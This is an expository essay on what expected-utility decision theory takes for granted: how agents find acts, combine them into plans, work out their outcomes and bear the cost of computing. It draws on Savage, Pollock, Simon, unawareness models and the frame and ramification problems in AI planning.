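# What expected-utility theory leaves out: finding acts, deriving their outcomes, and the cost of computation

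## What expected-utility theory takes as given

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose when it can't be sure of the outcome. Philosophers, economists and mathematicians have developed it over about three hundred years, and people now use it in finance, medicine, public policy and most of the social sciences. Its central doctrine, expected-utility theory, is that an agent should choose the available act whose possible outcomes are best on average, weighted by probability.

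To follow this advice, an agent needs a list of acts, a list of what might result from each, and some measure of how likely and how good each result is. The theory assumes the agent already has all of these. It doesn't explain how the agent gets them, or account for the thinking required. Several writers, including one of the theory's founders, have held that much of the difficulty of making decisions lies in this earlier work.

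### The rule

Let A be the set of acts open to the agent and O the set of outcomes, exactly one of which will come about. Write Pr(o | a) for the probability of outcome o if the agent performs act a, and U(o) for the utility of o, a number that measures how strongly the agent favours it. The expected utility of an act is then

EU(a) = Σ Pr(o | a) × U(o), summed over every outcome o in O,

and a rational agent picks an act that no alternative beats on this score. The philosopher Pollock (2003), in *The Logical Foundations of Decision-Theoretic Planning in Autonomous Agents*, introduces the same formula as a string of assumptions: that our task is to choose from a set of alternatives, that the possible outcomes form a tidy partition, that we know the probability of each outcome given each act, and that every outcome has a utility. (Philosophers disagree over whether Pr(o | a) should be an ordinary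 conditional probability or should count only what the act causes. Either reading leaves the same four assumptions standing.)

The agent must supply utilities that show how much better one outcome is than another, as well as which is better. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella when the chance of rain is 0.6. Being dry but encumbered is worth 5, being wet 0, and being dry with free hands 10. Taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 5 and leaving it 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so she should take it. If the three utilities are instead 4, 2 and 8, the outcomes are ranked in the same order, but taking the umbrella scores 4 and leaving it 4.4, so she should leave it. Only the zero point and the unit of the utility scale are arbitrary, as they are on a thermometer.

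### Savage's version

The statistician Leonard Savage gave the theory the form that most later writers start from. *The Foundations of Statistics* (Savage 1972, revised from the 1954 edition) separates what the agent is unsure of from what the agent can choose. A *state* is a description of the world that leaves no relevant aspect undescribed. A *consequence* (or outcome, as above) is anything that may happen to the person. An *act* is a function that assigns a consequence to each state, so two acts with the same consequences in every state count as one act. Only states have probabilities of their own, and Pr(o | a) is the total probability of the states in which a leads to o. For an act f, the formula becomes EU(f) = Σ P(s) × U(f(s)), summed over the states s.

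Savage begins with a person's preferences among acts and lays down seven postulates for them. The first requires that she can rank any two acts, ties allowed, and that the ranking is transitive, so if she ranks f no higher than g, and g no higher than h, then she ranks f no higher than h. Savage proves from these postulates that there are probabilities for the states and utilities for the consequences such that she prefers one act to another exactly when its expected utility is higher. These probabilities and utilities summarise a pattern in what she would choose, and she need never have consulted them.

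### The omelette

Savage gives the example of making an omelette. Your wife has broken five good eggs into a bowl when you come in and offer to finish the omelette. A sixth egg, which may be rotten, lies beside the bowl, and you must either use it in the omelette or waste it. You can break it into the bowl with the others, break it into a saucer to inspect it, or throw it away unopened.

The consequences in the table are Savage's. The utilities in brackets and the 0.1 probability that the egg is rotten are invented for illustration.

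| Act | Egg good (0.9) | Egg rotten (0.1) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break into bowl | six-egg omelette (100) | no omelette, five good eggs destroyed (0) | 90 |
| Break into saucer | six-egg omelette, saucer to wash (95) | five-egg omelette, saucer to wash (75) | 93 |
| Throw away | five-egg omelette, one good egg destroyed (70) | five-egg omelette (80) | 71 |

Using the saucer has the highest expected utility, by a small margin. With these utilities, it remains the best choice as long as the chance of a rotten egg is between 1/16 and 5/6. Below 1/16, the protection isn't worth the washing up, and above 5/6, the egg isn't worth the trouble of opening. This example shows expected-utility theory at its best, because it turns a vague sense that one should be careful into a definite answer and shows how much that answer depends on the chance that the egg is rotten.

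Thomason (2016), in *The Formalization of Practical Reasoning*, lists the omelette problem with fifteen other examples of deliberation, including a chess move, a dinner order and a factory schedule, and remarks that the reasoning in the omelette problem reduces to calculating an expected utility. This is a fair description of working from the decision table, but less so of the cook's whole deliberation, because somebody had to draw up the table first.

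### What came free

Expected-utility theory takes the list of acts as given. Savage says it is perhaps not too great an oversimplification to say that there are only three. But a cook could also sniff the egg, ask how old it is, or float it in a glass of water, since an old egg tends to rise. Suppose the glass is already on the counter, the test is reliable, and it lowers utility by 2 units, compared with 5 for the saucer. Then floating the egg scores 0.9 × 98 + 0.1 × 78 = 96, which is higher than anything in the table. Nothing in the original calculation showed that a better act was missing.

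The act in the second row, breaking an egg into a saucer, is already a small plan with a condition in it. To make a six-egg omelette, the cook must then inspect the egg and tip it into the bowl if it is good or discard it if it is not. Savage knows that acts have such structure. When he considers that a ruined omelette would raise the further question of what to eat, he replies that the list of acts was incomplete and that "break into bowl" should be replaced by several acts, such as breaking the egg into the bowl and, in case of disaster, having toast. This is a correct way to list the acts, but the cook still has to think of toast. Decision theory does not explain what actions are or how a set of them becomes available to the person choosing.

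Whoever filled in the six cells of Savage's table knew that one rotten egg ruins five good ones, that a good egg survives being moved from saucer to bowl, and that a rotten egg is obvious once opened. Savage proposes that a cook who does not know the first of these facts should recognise four states instead of two, pairing each condition of the egg with each answer to whether one bad egg spoils an omelette. The table grows from six cells to twelve, and the ignorance becomes ordinary uncertainty. This method works for any question the cook has thought to ask, but it does not produce the question, and somebody must still work out what happens in each of the twelve cells. That work is not trivial even for an egg. Artificial intelligence researchers adopted cracking an egg into a bowl as a benchmark for formalising common sense, and Thomason reports that the reasoning proved complex and required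 a great deal of background knowledge. He adds that Savage left that part of the problem out.

Expected-utility theory also takes the utilities as given, which requires a demanding condition. An outcome can have a single utility only if it could not come about in two ways that differ in value. Once a modeller has met that condition for the decision in hand, the theory treats the outcome as *unrefinable*, meaning that any further detail would make no difference to the choice. "No omelette, and five good eggs destroyed" is given a single utility of 0, but it does not obviously meet the condition. In Savage's own discussion, the morning could continue with toast at home or with the family at a restaurant, and there is also a wife who is "justifiably furious".

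The same difficulty arises in more serious examples. Thoma, in *Decision Theory*, compares a year on a sailing boat with a year at home. The boat has an even chance of being seaworthy, with a utility of 200 if it is and 20 if it is not, so its expected utility is 110, compared with 100 for staying at home. She later calls this statement of the problem "hopelessly underspecified", since the value of life on an undamaged boat depends on whether the money lasts. She cites a test from the philosopher James Joyce, under which a description of an outcome is too thin if the agent would strictly prefer that outcome with some further circumstance to the same outcome without it. Few descriptions short enough for a person to write would pass this test.

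Savage derives utilities from preferences instead of asking for them directly, but the person must still supply those preferences by making a great many hypothetical choices. For the cook, six consequences and two states give 36 functions from states to consequences, and Savage counts each one as an act. The cook can perform only three of them. One of the other 33 gives a six-egg omelette if the egg is rotten and destroys five eggs if it is good. Savage's theorem assumes that the person has ranked all 36 acts and infinitely many more, because his postulates hold only in a world with infinitely many states. To meet that condition, the states would have to describe the egg together with something like an endless series of coin tosses.

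The probability of 0.1 was also taken as given, although critics of the kind considered here have complained about this less. The computer scientist Loui, in *Defeasible Specification of Utilities*, assumes that research on evidence will eventually provide usable probabilities and that research on planning already has ways of composing sequences of actions, which leaves the utilities of outcomes still to be supplied.

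Finally, the theory assumes that arithmetic takes no time or effort. The table required only six multiplications and three additions, so nobody would object in the case of the omelette, but the assumption is much broader. Savage notes that a person who is logical in his sense "cannot be uncertain about decidable mathematical propositions" and could state the ten-thousandth digit of π on demand.

### The critique and its authors

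The critique has three parts, each about something the theory takes as given. First, an agent has to search for acts and combine simple ones into compound ones, but the theory begins after this search is over. Second, the agent has to infer an act's ramifications, the further effects that its description doesn't list, from that description and background knowledge, and this inference takes time and may fail. Third, the theory assumes that the utility an agent gives an outcome before analysing it will stay the same when the agent replaces the outcome with more detailed ones (a refinement). The formula leaves out the effort that each of these steps takes.

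Several authors contributed to this case, beginning with Savage himself. He observes that his principle, "Look before you leap", carried to its logical end, would require a person to choose now, in the most minute detail, one policy for the rest of his life. He finds this "utterly ridiculous" because the task is far beyond human ability; we could not even plan a picnic this way. He proposes applying the theory inside artificially small worlds instead, but admits that he cannot formulate criteria for selecting them. Binmore (2017), in *On the Foundations of Decision Theory*, complains that later Bayesians proceed as though the theory were the rational way to choose in all circumstances.

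Herbert Simon, who studied how organisations make decisions, had pointed out by 1947 how far their practice departs from the ideal. The philosopher Ian Hacking argued in 1967 that a formal theory could allow for uncertainty about mathematics, which Savage's theory excludes. Pollock argued that agents must often choose acts in groups, as plans, rather than one at a time. Jon Doyle and Richmond Thomason objected that the theory doesn't explain where acts come from or allow outcomes to be refined. They argued that this matters for artificial intelligence because a machine in unforeseen circumstances has to formulate its own decision problems before it can solve them.

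In *Defeasible Decisions*, a paper that dates from 1989, Loui (2013) imagines telephoning the decision theorist Howard Raiffa from San Francisco airport for help deciding whether to rent an Alfa Romeo. Raiffa asks for all the relevant distinctions among states, all the effects of events and all the available courses of action. Loui protests that he has no time to list them, and Raiffa tells him to keep to the important ones. Loui gives Raiffa two possible answers to the question of how important they must be. One is to build a model of the expected utility of leaving various considerations out. The other is to start with whatever comes to mind and refine the model later. Loui thinks that Bayesians want the first answer to be the only legitimate one, and that the second makes more sense.

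### Two kinds of idealisation

Every theory leaves things out, so the fact that real cooks are slower than ideal cooks is a weak objection to expected-utility theory. A physicist who ignores air resistance when computing the fall of a stone gets a nearly right answer, and knows how to correct for the air and roughly how much difference it will make. Some simplifications in the omelette example are similar. Real eggs come in more conditions than good and rotten, but adding a third column for a doubtful egg would probably change the expected utilities by only a few points, and using the saucer would still have the highest. Ignoring the time arithmetic takes is equally harmless in this example, since the sums take less time than washing the saucer.

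A chess player knows the rules and the position and can see every legal move, but doesn't know where the moves lead. Thomason puts the number of possible continuations on the order of 10^43. An agent that was given the consequences of every line of play, and could compare them without effort, would know the value of every position against best play and have nothing left to deliberate about. This idealisation doesn't give an approximate solution to the player's problem, and a small correction wouldn't make it one, because it assumes the knowledge and comparisons that the player has to work out.

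The same assumption can be harmless when making breakfast but disastrous when playing chess, and the formula does not distinguish the two cases. A defender may reply that the theory is only a standard for judging choices and so can idealise freely, but anyone who wants to use it to make a choice still has to obtain the acts, outcomes and utilities, starting with the acts.

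## Finding the acts and combining them

A few simple acts can be combined into a great many compound ones. Suppose a person has a free Saturday and twenty errands she could run. If she can run any number of them and the order doesn't matter, she has 2^20 = 1,048,576 sets of errands to choose from, counting the empty set. If the order matters, because the bank shuts at noon, and she has time for exactly five, she has 20 × 19 × 18 × 17 × 16 = 1,860,480 sequences. The number of options grows much faster when her choice can depend on what she learns. If she will learn the answers to ten yes-or-no questions (is it raining, is the car free) and then run a single errand, there are 1,024 possible combinations of answers. A plan names an errand for each combination, so there are 20^1024 possible plans, a number with 1,333 digits.

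With ten states and five consequences, there are 5^10 = 9,765,625 of Savage's functions from states to consequences. The person could carry out any of the million sets of errands if she had the time, but she could perform almost none of these functions, just as the cook could perform only 3 of 36. One function, for example, might give her a week in Rome if the bus is late and a broken leg if it is on time. The list of functions doesn't show which ones she can perform, so she has to find them by starting from her errands and working out the consequences of each.

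If the values of errands added up, she could score the twenty errands separately and run every one with a positive score, without comparing a million sets. But values often don't add up. Suppose one medicine would raise a patient's utility by 10 and another would raise it by 30, but taking both would lower it by 50. Nobody could calculate the −50 from the 10 and the 30 alone, because another pair of medicines with the same separate values might be worth 40 together. The pair therefore needs an extra number. Twenty acts have 190 pairs and 1,140 triples, and if any combination might interact, each of the million sets needs its own value.

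Pollock points out that classical decision theory leaves open whether an agent could perform several of the alternatives at once. If she could take two medicines together, for example, the expected value of taking the first would include the chance that she also takes the second. He therefore stipulates that an act's expected value is the value of performing it and none of the others. Someone then has to add "take both" to the list as a further act.

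### One decision, how to live

Savage accepts compound acts and treats a whole chain of decisions as one decision, the choice of a plan. His model for this is the design of experiments. Most experimenters of his day, Savage writes, thought a statistician's job was to draw conclusions from data already gathered. Statisticians thought it short-sighted to gather data without a method of analysis in view, and wanted to choose the experiment and the analysis together. The same reasoning extends to later decisions, since the right experiment may depend on what the experimenter will do with the result, and that may depend on what she does next year. In the limit, a person makes a single decision now about how to live. That decision already provides for every contingency, so she has nothing to wait for, and Savage accordingly calls acts and decisions timeless.

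Savage rejected this demand because the task is too large, not because she might come to regret her policy. He sees some truth in both "Look before you leap" and the opposing proverb about crossing bridges when you come to them, so he thinks one should look first as long as looking doesn't take too much time or effort. This qualification is sensible, but his formal theory has no term for the time and effort that looking takes.

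### Pollock's case against optimal plans

Savage's remedy was to restrict the problem to a small world. Pollock argues in *Against Optimality* that this doesn't remove the difficulty for an agent with many purposes, because the best plan for a small problem may not be part of the best plan for a larger one.

His argument starts from acts that go wrong when an agent chooses them separately. A delivery vehicle with a low battery has to decide whether to recharge before delivering a package, and where. Considered separately, the best choices may be to recharge first and to use the cheap station across town. But if other jobs will then keep the vehicle across town all afternoon, it might do better to deliver the package first, or to pay more at a nearer station.

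In another of his examples, the acts help each other. An agent with a one-ton truck wants to move a ton of gold and a ton of silver. The agent can carry both at once and risk damaging the springs, or make two trips. The figures below are illustrative.

| Plan | Value of goods moved | Costs | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold only | 100 | 10 for the trip | 90 |
| Silver only | 60 | 10 for the trip | 50 |
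| Both on one trip | 160 | 10 for the trip, 40 expected damage | 110 |
| Gold on one trip, silver on another | 160 | 20 for two trips | 140 |

An agent that compares single trips will overload the truck. The best option is a pair of trips, neither of which the agent would choose when comparing trips one at a time. Pollock concludes that an agent should choose among plans, which are groups of acts considered as a unit, and that a single act is rational only because it belongs to a rationally chosen plan.

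A follower of Savage can accept all of this, because adding the missing last row to the table solves the problem. Pollock grants that Savage seems to have intended plans to be chosen this way. The serious disagreement is about which plans an agent must choose between.

Some rival plans exclude each other, but many could both be carried out. An office robot with orders to deliver one copy of a document to either of two offices could deliver to both, but it shouldn't, because the second delivery takes effort and gains nothing. Pollock says that two plans *compete weakly* when carrying out both has a lower expected value than carrying out at least one of them alone. This relation doesn't divide plans into separate sets of alternatives. A bride wants exactly one borrowed item and exactly one blue item. Her necklace is borrowed, her scarf is borrowed and blue, and her garter is blue. The scarf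 competes with both the necklace and the garter, but those two don't compete with each other. The expected-utility formula requires a set of alternatives from which the agent takes exactly one, and the scarf's rivals are not such a set because the bride can wear both.

A more serious problem is that an agent may never adopt any plan if it may adopt one only when no competitor has a higher expected value. A plan of limited scope can nearly always be improved by adding another useful step. Suppose delivering to office 1 is worth 10 and delivering to office 2 is worth 8. "Deliver to office 2, then recharge the battery" may be worth 13, and it still competes with delivering to office 1. That plan loses to "deliver to office 1, then recharge", at 15, which loses to a plan for office 2 with two extra errands. Pollock rejects a ban on merging unrelated plans, such as delivering the document and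 recharging, because it would also rule out the right answer in the gold and silver example, which merges two unrelated trips.

Only a *universal plan*, which prescribes what to do in every situation for the rest of the agent's existence, leaves no room for extra steps. Pollock agrees that universal plans can plausibly be ranked by expected value, but no agent could write one. An agent that distinguished situations by only 300 yes-or-no properties would face 2^300 possible situations, about 10^90. He compares this with an estimate of 10^78 elementary particles in the universe.

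Such numbers don't always put the best plan out of reach, as one of Pollock's puzzles shows. A table holds 300 numbered blocks, each with its own button. Pressing a button costs $2 and sends a robot arm to remove the block, which earns $100. The arm always succeeds with a clean block but succeeds only one time in ten with a greasy one, and each block has an even chance of being greasy. You have 300 chances to press, and between presses you may pay $1 to see which blocks remain. The blocks have 2^600 possible conditions, so nobody could write out a complete policy. Yet everyone Pollock asked quickly found the best plan, which is to press each button once and never look. A press on an untouched block brings in 0.5 × $100 + 0.5 × $10 − $2 = $53 on average. A press on a block that has survived one attempt, and so must be greasy, brings in an average of $8. None of the planning programs Pollock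 had surveyed could solve the problem. He concludes that a planner needs to consider only the situations its own plan might lead to. The puzzle also shows that an agent can sometimes recognise an optimal plan without surveying the alternatives, when the problem has enough regularity.

A defender of optimality can also object to how the ranking of the office plans reversed. The robot can recharge whichever office gets the document. If the rest of its day is the same in both cases and doesn't interact with the delivery, delivering to office 1 is always better by 2. The ranking reversed only because one plan included an extra errand. In Savage's terms, "deliver to office 1" is a partial description that fits many complete acts, so its expected value is undefined until someone specifies the rest.

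An optimum may still exist. An agent with finitely many simple acts, a limited life and a limited speed can perform only finitely many sequences of acts. If it can also tell only finitely many situations apart, it has finitely many complete policies. Savage proves from his first postulate that every finite set of acts contains one to which the person prefers no other. Infinite sets can lack a best member. Savage's example is a choice among all incomes strictly less than $100,000 a year, where a higher income is always available. But a defender of expected-utility theory can settle for an income within a penny of the limit. As long as utilities have an upper bound, some act always comes within any given margin of the highest utility that the available acts can reach or approach.

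So Pollock's logical claim that there may be no optimal plan holds for plans that can always be extended, but not for complete policies in a finite problem. These replies don't weaken his practical claim that real agents can't find optimal plans outside small or unusually regular problems.

### Locally global planning

Pollock's alternative keeps expected values but changes what the agent compares. At any time an agent has adopted a number of plans and not yet carried them out. Merged together, these make up its *master plan*. The master plan covers only the circumstances that the agent's plans happen to mention, so it stays small: thirty plans of ten steps each come to 300 instructions. The agent judges a new idea by the difference it would make to the whole. If M is the master plan, C a proposed change to it, and M∆C the result of making the change, then the marginal expected value of C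 is

MEV(C, M) = EV(M∆C) − EV(M),

and Pollock holds that it is rational to make the change exactly when this is positive. He calls the theory *locally global planning*, because the agent builds small plans but evaluates them by their effect on the master plan.

A change must be able to delete several plans and add several others, as the truck example shows. Suppose the agent has already adopted the single overloaded trip, worth 110. Replacing it with the gold trip alone would lose 20, and replacing it with the silver trip alone would lose 60, but replacing it with both would gain 30. An agent that considered only one-for-one replacements would never give up the overloaded trip.

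Under this rule an agent acts on the best master plan it has when the time comes to act, and keeps improving the rest, without ever declaring a plan optimal. To make the calculation manageable, Pollock lets the agent presume that a new plan adds its own expected value to the total, unless there is reason to think otherwise. With the two medicines there is such a reason, and the agent has to notice it. Pollock thinks programs could search for this kind of interference, but he leaves open whether they could do it efficiently.

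He also leaves open where the proposals come from. His formula evaluates a change once somebody has thought of it, and he says a complete theory would have to explain how the agent selects changes to consider. He tentatively suggests that the agent adopt goals and work backwards from them, asking what would achieve a goal, then what would make that possible, until it reaches conditions that already hold. This is a reasonable account of how people find many of their plans. It doesn't cover plans that come from discovering a use for something by chance, and it requires the agent to know what tends to achieve what.

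### Acts that the agent may be unable to perform

An act on the list may turn out to be impossible. Pollock (2002), in *Rational Choice and Action Omnipotence*, considers someone choosing between going to a film and staying at home with a book. She can get to the film only by bus, and there is an even chance of a bus strike. Suppose the film is worth 10, the book 6, and waiting in vain for a bus 0. The expected-utility formula weights outcomes by their probability *given that the agent performs the act*. Given that she goes to the film, she sees it, so going scores 10 and the book scores 6. The risk of a strike doesn't affect the calculation, but it should keep her at home, because trying to go has an expected value of only 5.

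Pollock finds no acts that can't fail, so the formula can't be repaired by applying it only to such acts. Even simple bodily movements can fail. If someone offers you $10 to wiggle your left index finger in ten minutes, or $100 to wiggle the right one, which is numb and may not have recovered by then, your choice should take into account the chance that you'll be able to move it. Evaluating decisions instead of acts doesn't work either, because the two can have different consequences. Deciding to run for Congress might make your wife angry even if actually running would not, and her anger at the decision is a poor guide to whether you should run. Nor can people always try to do something. If you watch a wooden block burn to ash and someone then asks you to paint it red, nothing you do would count as trying. And because you always decide before you act, you can't be certain when you decide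 what you will be able to try later.

Pollock therefore changes the measure. Let "nothing" stand for performing none of the alternatives. His score for an act A is

P(can try A) × [EV(try A) − EV(nothing, given that one can try A)].

Without the subtraction, the calculation can favour the wrong act. Suppose you will receive $10 whatever you do. Act A would raise your total to $20, but there is only an even chance that you will be able to try it. Act B would raise your total to $11 and is certain to be possible. Multiplying each total by the chance of being able to try the act gives 0.5 × $20 = $10 for A and $11 for B, which wrongly ranks B higher. Pollock's measure uses only what each act adds, giving 0.5 × $10 = $5 for A and $1 for B.

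Pollock then shows that ranking acts by this score is the same as ranking policies of the form "try to do A if you can, and otherwise do nothing" by ordinary expected value, which narrows the dispute. A follower of Savage would say that the strike belongs among the states, and that "set out for the film" is a function that leads to the film in one state and the bus stop in the other. Pollock knows that practical decision analysts proceed this way, and he allows that one could read his proposal as a new interpretation of classical theory, with conditional policies in place of acts. On that reading the formula stays the same, but for each act the agent must also judge how likely she is to be able to attempt it and how likely the attempt is to succeed.

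### When to stop looking

If finding acts takes effort, an agent has to decide when she has found enough. Herbert Simon's answer was *satisficing*, a word he coined in 1956 from "satisfy" and "suffice". The agent sets an aspiration level, examines options one at a time, and takes the first that reaches it. If she searches for a while without success, she lowers the level, as a dealer does when he cuts the price of a car that has stood unsold for a month.

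Pollock's rule resembles satisficing, but he distinguishes the two. Simon's satisficer rejects any plan that falls short of her threshold, even if it is better than nothing, and is content with a plan that reaches it. Pollock's agent accepts any plan that improves on what it has and replaces it as soon as it finds a better one. This avoids having to justify a threshold, as the satisficer must, but leaves the agent without her rule for when to stop searching.

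In simple cases mathematics can supply the reason. Suppose that each look costs c and turns up one option, whose value is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, independently of the others. The agent's best option so far is worth x. A further look improves on it only if the new value v is greater than x, and then by v − x. The average improvement is the integral of v − x from x to 1, which comes to (1 − x)²/2. She should go on while this exceeds the cost of looking, and stop at the value of x where

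(1 − x)²/2 = c, which gives x = 1 − √(2c).

She only needs to think one look ahead. The best option she has found never gets worse, so if the next look isn't worth taking now, no later look will be either.

With c = 0.02, the threshold is 0.8. Each look has a one in five chance of reaching it, so the search takes five looks on average. The option she accepts is worth between 0.8 and 1, with an average of 0.9. Subtracting 0.1 for the five looks leaves 0.8. Other thresholds do worse. With a threshold of 0.95, she needs twenty looks on average and nets 0.975 − 0.4 = 0.575. With a threshold of 0.5, she needs two looks on average and nets 0.75 − 0.04 = 0.71. If c is four times as large, the best threshold falls to 0.6.

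A defender of expected utility would welcome this result. The agent who stops at 0.8 behaves exactly like a satisficer, because stopping there maximises her expected utility once the cost of the search is included. On this view, expected-utility theory itself recommends satisficing when searching is costly, so the two aren't rivals.

The calculation relies on the agent's assumption that the values of the options she hasn't found are spread evenly between 0 and 1. If they were actually spread evenly between 0 and 0.7, the correct threshold would be about 0.53, but she would wait for 0.8 and search forever, losing 0.02 each time. Simon's cruder agent, who lowers her standard after a run of failures, would eventually stop. So would a more careful optimiser who started with probabilities for several possible spreads and revised them as she searched, provided that she had considered the true spread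 or something near it.

The model also assumes that the agent learns an option's value as soon as she finds it, and that each option she finds is independent of the last. But when a person thinks up plans, her second idea is usually a variation on her first, and she may take longer to evaluate an idea than to come up with it.

### What nobody has thought of

In the stopping problem the agent doesn't know which options she will find, but she can describe them all in advance as numbers between 0 and 1. Economists and computer scientists use the word *unawareness* for a deeper kind of ignorance, in which the agent hasn't thought of a possibility at all. For example, a householder who has never thought of hurricanes has no column for them in her table, and her probabilities can add up to 1 without one. If she had thought of a hurricane and given it a probability of 0.01, her table would include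 a column for it.

Grant and Quiggin (2008), in *Bounded rationality and small worlds*, ask when such a person will choose well anyway. They describe the full situation with two lists of statements. Nature determines which statements on the first list are true, such as "the fourth named storm of the year makes landfall at Galveston", and the decision-maker determines which on the second are true, such as "she buys flood insurance for her house in Houston". She is aware of only some of the statements on each list, so she can be unaware of her own possible acts as well as of events. She maximises expected utility over the statements she is aware of. Grant and Quiggin give conditions under which her choice is also part of the best choice for someone aware of every statement.

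Write r for the utility that comes from the matters she has considered and w for the utility that comes from the rest. Total utility must have the form u = r + w + krw, where k is a constant and both 1 + kr and 1 + kw are always positive. The events she has considered must also be independent of the events she hasn't. Expected utility is then

E(u) = E(w) + [1 + kE(w)] × E(r).

The term in square brackets is positive, so a higher E(r) means a higher E(u) whatever happens in the part of the world she has overlooked, and maximising E(r) also maximises E(u). (If k is 0, the two parts add, and she doesn't need independence.) These conditions hold, for example, when the independence condition holds, all the consequences are sums of money, and her willingness to take a given gamble doesn't depend on how rich she is.

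The two medicines violate these conditions. Suppose the patient knows only about the medicine worth 10. She takes it, but somebody who knew about both would take only the other, worth 30. The formula fits the three values if k = −0.3, since 10 + 30 − 0.3 × 300 = −50. But then 1 + kw = 1 − 0.3 × 30 = −8, which isn't positive. The medicine she has never heard of would turn the benefit of the one she knows into a harm if she took both. Grant and Quiggin have stated precisely when a small world is safe to use, which Savage said he couldn't do in general. But their conditions are hard to use from inside the small world, because the patient would have to know something about w to check that it never reverses the ranking of her options.

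Recent models describe how awareness changes, but the modeller still has to supply the acts. *Kuhn's Theorem for Games of the Extensive Form with Unawareness* (2025), a study of games whose players may not know all their own moves, restricts each player's strategy to the actions she is aware of. It gives the example of a writer who hits the wrong keys and triggers a command she didn't know the software had, but it excludes such accidents because the model is meant as a benchmark for rational play. The unknown command is in the game only because the modeller knows about it and put it there.

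*When a Reinforcement Learning Agent Encounters Unknown Unknowns* (2025) deals with an agent that learns by trial and error. At first the agent is aware of only some of the states its environment can be in, and it becomes aware of others when it reaches them. Its set of actions stays the same throughout, so it can't discover new things to do.

Halpern, Piermont and Vierø (2026), in *Unintended Consequences*, use the story of a governor in colonial India who offered a bounty for dead cobras. Local people bred cobras for the money, many escaped, and the city ended up with more cobras than before. In their model, the governor expects a utility of −1 with the bounty and −2 without it. He offers the bounty and gets −5. He then has to abandon his view of the situation, because it can't explain what he sees. The model specifies the beliefs he will adopt next, but Halpern and colleagues interpret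 these as the analyst's description of how he will behave, and don't assume he had them in mind beforehand.

They then consider an agent who suspects that her picture is incomplete but can't say what is missing. She gives each act a a probability ξ(a) of leading to something she couldn't have foreseen, and gives all such surprises a single value v*. If V(a) is the act's value according to her present beliefs, its adjusted value is

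V*(a) = ξ(a) × v* + [1 − ξ(a)] × V(a).

An agent who expects surprises to be good will sometimes try an unfamiliar act because it is unfamiliar, especially if she expects little from the familiar ones, while an agent who expects bad surprises will stick to what she knows. Suppose the governor had given the bounty a 0.3 chance of producing a surprise, valued that surprise at −5, and expected no surprise from doing nothing. The bounty would have scored 0.3 × (−5) + 0.7 × (−1) = −2.2, and he would have done nothing instead.

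This improves on a theory in which the agent can't doubt her own list. But she has to supply ξ and v* herself, and it is hard to see what she could base them on except how often and how badly similar plans have surprised her. These numbers can give her reason to hesitate over an act, but they don't help her find a better one. The governor couldn't have used them to work out that people might farm snakes. But he already knew that cobras breed, that the bounty was worth having, and that nobody would ask where a dead snake had come from, and he might have worked it out from those facts.

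## Working out what an act would bring about

The governor who paid for dead cobras chose his act under the description "offering a bounty". That description was true, but he was also making cobras worth breeding, and nobody had described the act to him that way. Agents always choose among acts using descriptions that state some of the facts and leave the rest to be inferred. Before an agent can fill in one cell of a decision table, she has to work out which outcome follows from the descriptions of the act and the situation, together with what she knows about how the world works. If that knowledge is certain, she deduces the outcome. If it is only probable, she still has to deduce which outcomes are possible, and then calculate their probabilities from probabilities she already has.

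### Unstacking a block

Researchers in artificial intelligence wanted machines to make such deductions, so they had to write every premise down. Most early planning programs used some version of the *situation calculus*, a formal language that John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes set out in 1969. Haddawy and Rendell (1990), in *Planning and decision theory*, illustrate it with toy blocks. T(p, s) means that fact p holds in situation s, and Do(a, s) is the situation that results from performing action a in s. This axiom describes taking block x off block y and putting it on the table:

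T(ON(x, y), s) ∧ T(CLEAR(x), s) → T(ON-TABLE(x), Do(UNSTACK(x, y), s)) ∧ T(CLEAR(y), Do(UNSTACK(x, y), s)).

If x is on y and nothing is on x, then after the agent unstacks x from y, x is on the table and nothing is on y. For example, in situation s₀, block A is on B, B is on C, and nothing is on A. The agent then unstacks A from B, which results in situation s₁. Deriving three facts about s₁ requires three different kinds of premise.

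1. *A is on the table.* Put A for x, B for y and s₀ for s in the axiom. Both conditions hold, so the conclusion follows. This is a direct effect, because the axiom for the action mentions it.
2. *A is no longer on B.* The axiom doesn't mention this. It follows from a general law that a block on the table isn't on another block: T(ON-TABLE(x), s) → ¬T(ON(x, y), s). This is an indirect effect, or ramification.
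3. *B is still on C.* Anyone would say so, but nothing above implies it. The premises are consistent with a story in which B slides off C as the agent lifts A. To rule this out, somebody must add that unstacking one block leaves every other block where it was: T(ON(u, v), s) ∧ u ≠ x → T(ON(u, v), Do(UNSTACK(x, y), s)). Even then the conclusion follows only if another premise states that A and B are different blocks.

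### What stays the same and what else changes

The added premise about B and C is a *frame axiom*, a statement that some action leaves some fact unchanged. A complete description needs a great many of them, since moving block A doesn't change A's size, B's colour, or nearly anything else. If there are 50 kinds of action and 200 kinds of fact, and each action changes five of them, there are 250 effects to describe and 9,750 cases where an action leaves a fact unchanged. The *frame problem*, in its original sense, is the problem of having to write down all these axioms and reason with them.

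Cordell Green's planning program of 1969 searched for a proof that some reachable situation satisfied the goal, and took the required actions from that proof. Haddawy and Rendell call the method extremely inefficient because of all the frame axioms. Two years later, Richard Fikes and Nils Nilsson avoided these axioms in a program called STRIPS. For each action, STRIPS has a precondition, a list of facts to delete and a list of facts to add. Unstacking A from B deletes "A is on B" and adds "A is on the table" and "B is clear". Every other fact stays the same by default.

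In 1991 Raymond Reiter found a comparably short solution within logic itself. He used one axiom for each kind of fact. Under one such axiom, B is on C after an action exactly when the action put it there, or it was already there and the action didn't remove it. This approach takes 200 axioms in the example above, compared with 9,750 under the older method. As a problem of notation, the frame problem now looks manageable. But STRIPS and Reiter's axioms both require someone to have listed everything that an action changes.

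That list is hard to complete because changes cause other changes. Suppose a paper tag is stuck to the side of A. When A goes down to the table, the tag goes too, although no rule for unstacking mentions tags. Adding tags to the list for unstacking would only deal with tags. A general law, such as "whatever is stuck to a block is at the same height as the block", covers every such case but doesn't determine what happens to the tag. Before the move, the tag was stuck to A and high up. Under the law, both facts can't still be true after the move. Either the tag came down with A, or it came off and stayed in the air. Each possibility satisfies the law and changes exactly one further fact, so a rule of changing as few facts as possible doesn't settle which one happened. The *ramification problem* is how to derive all the indirect effects of an action, and only those, without listing them one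 by one.

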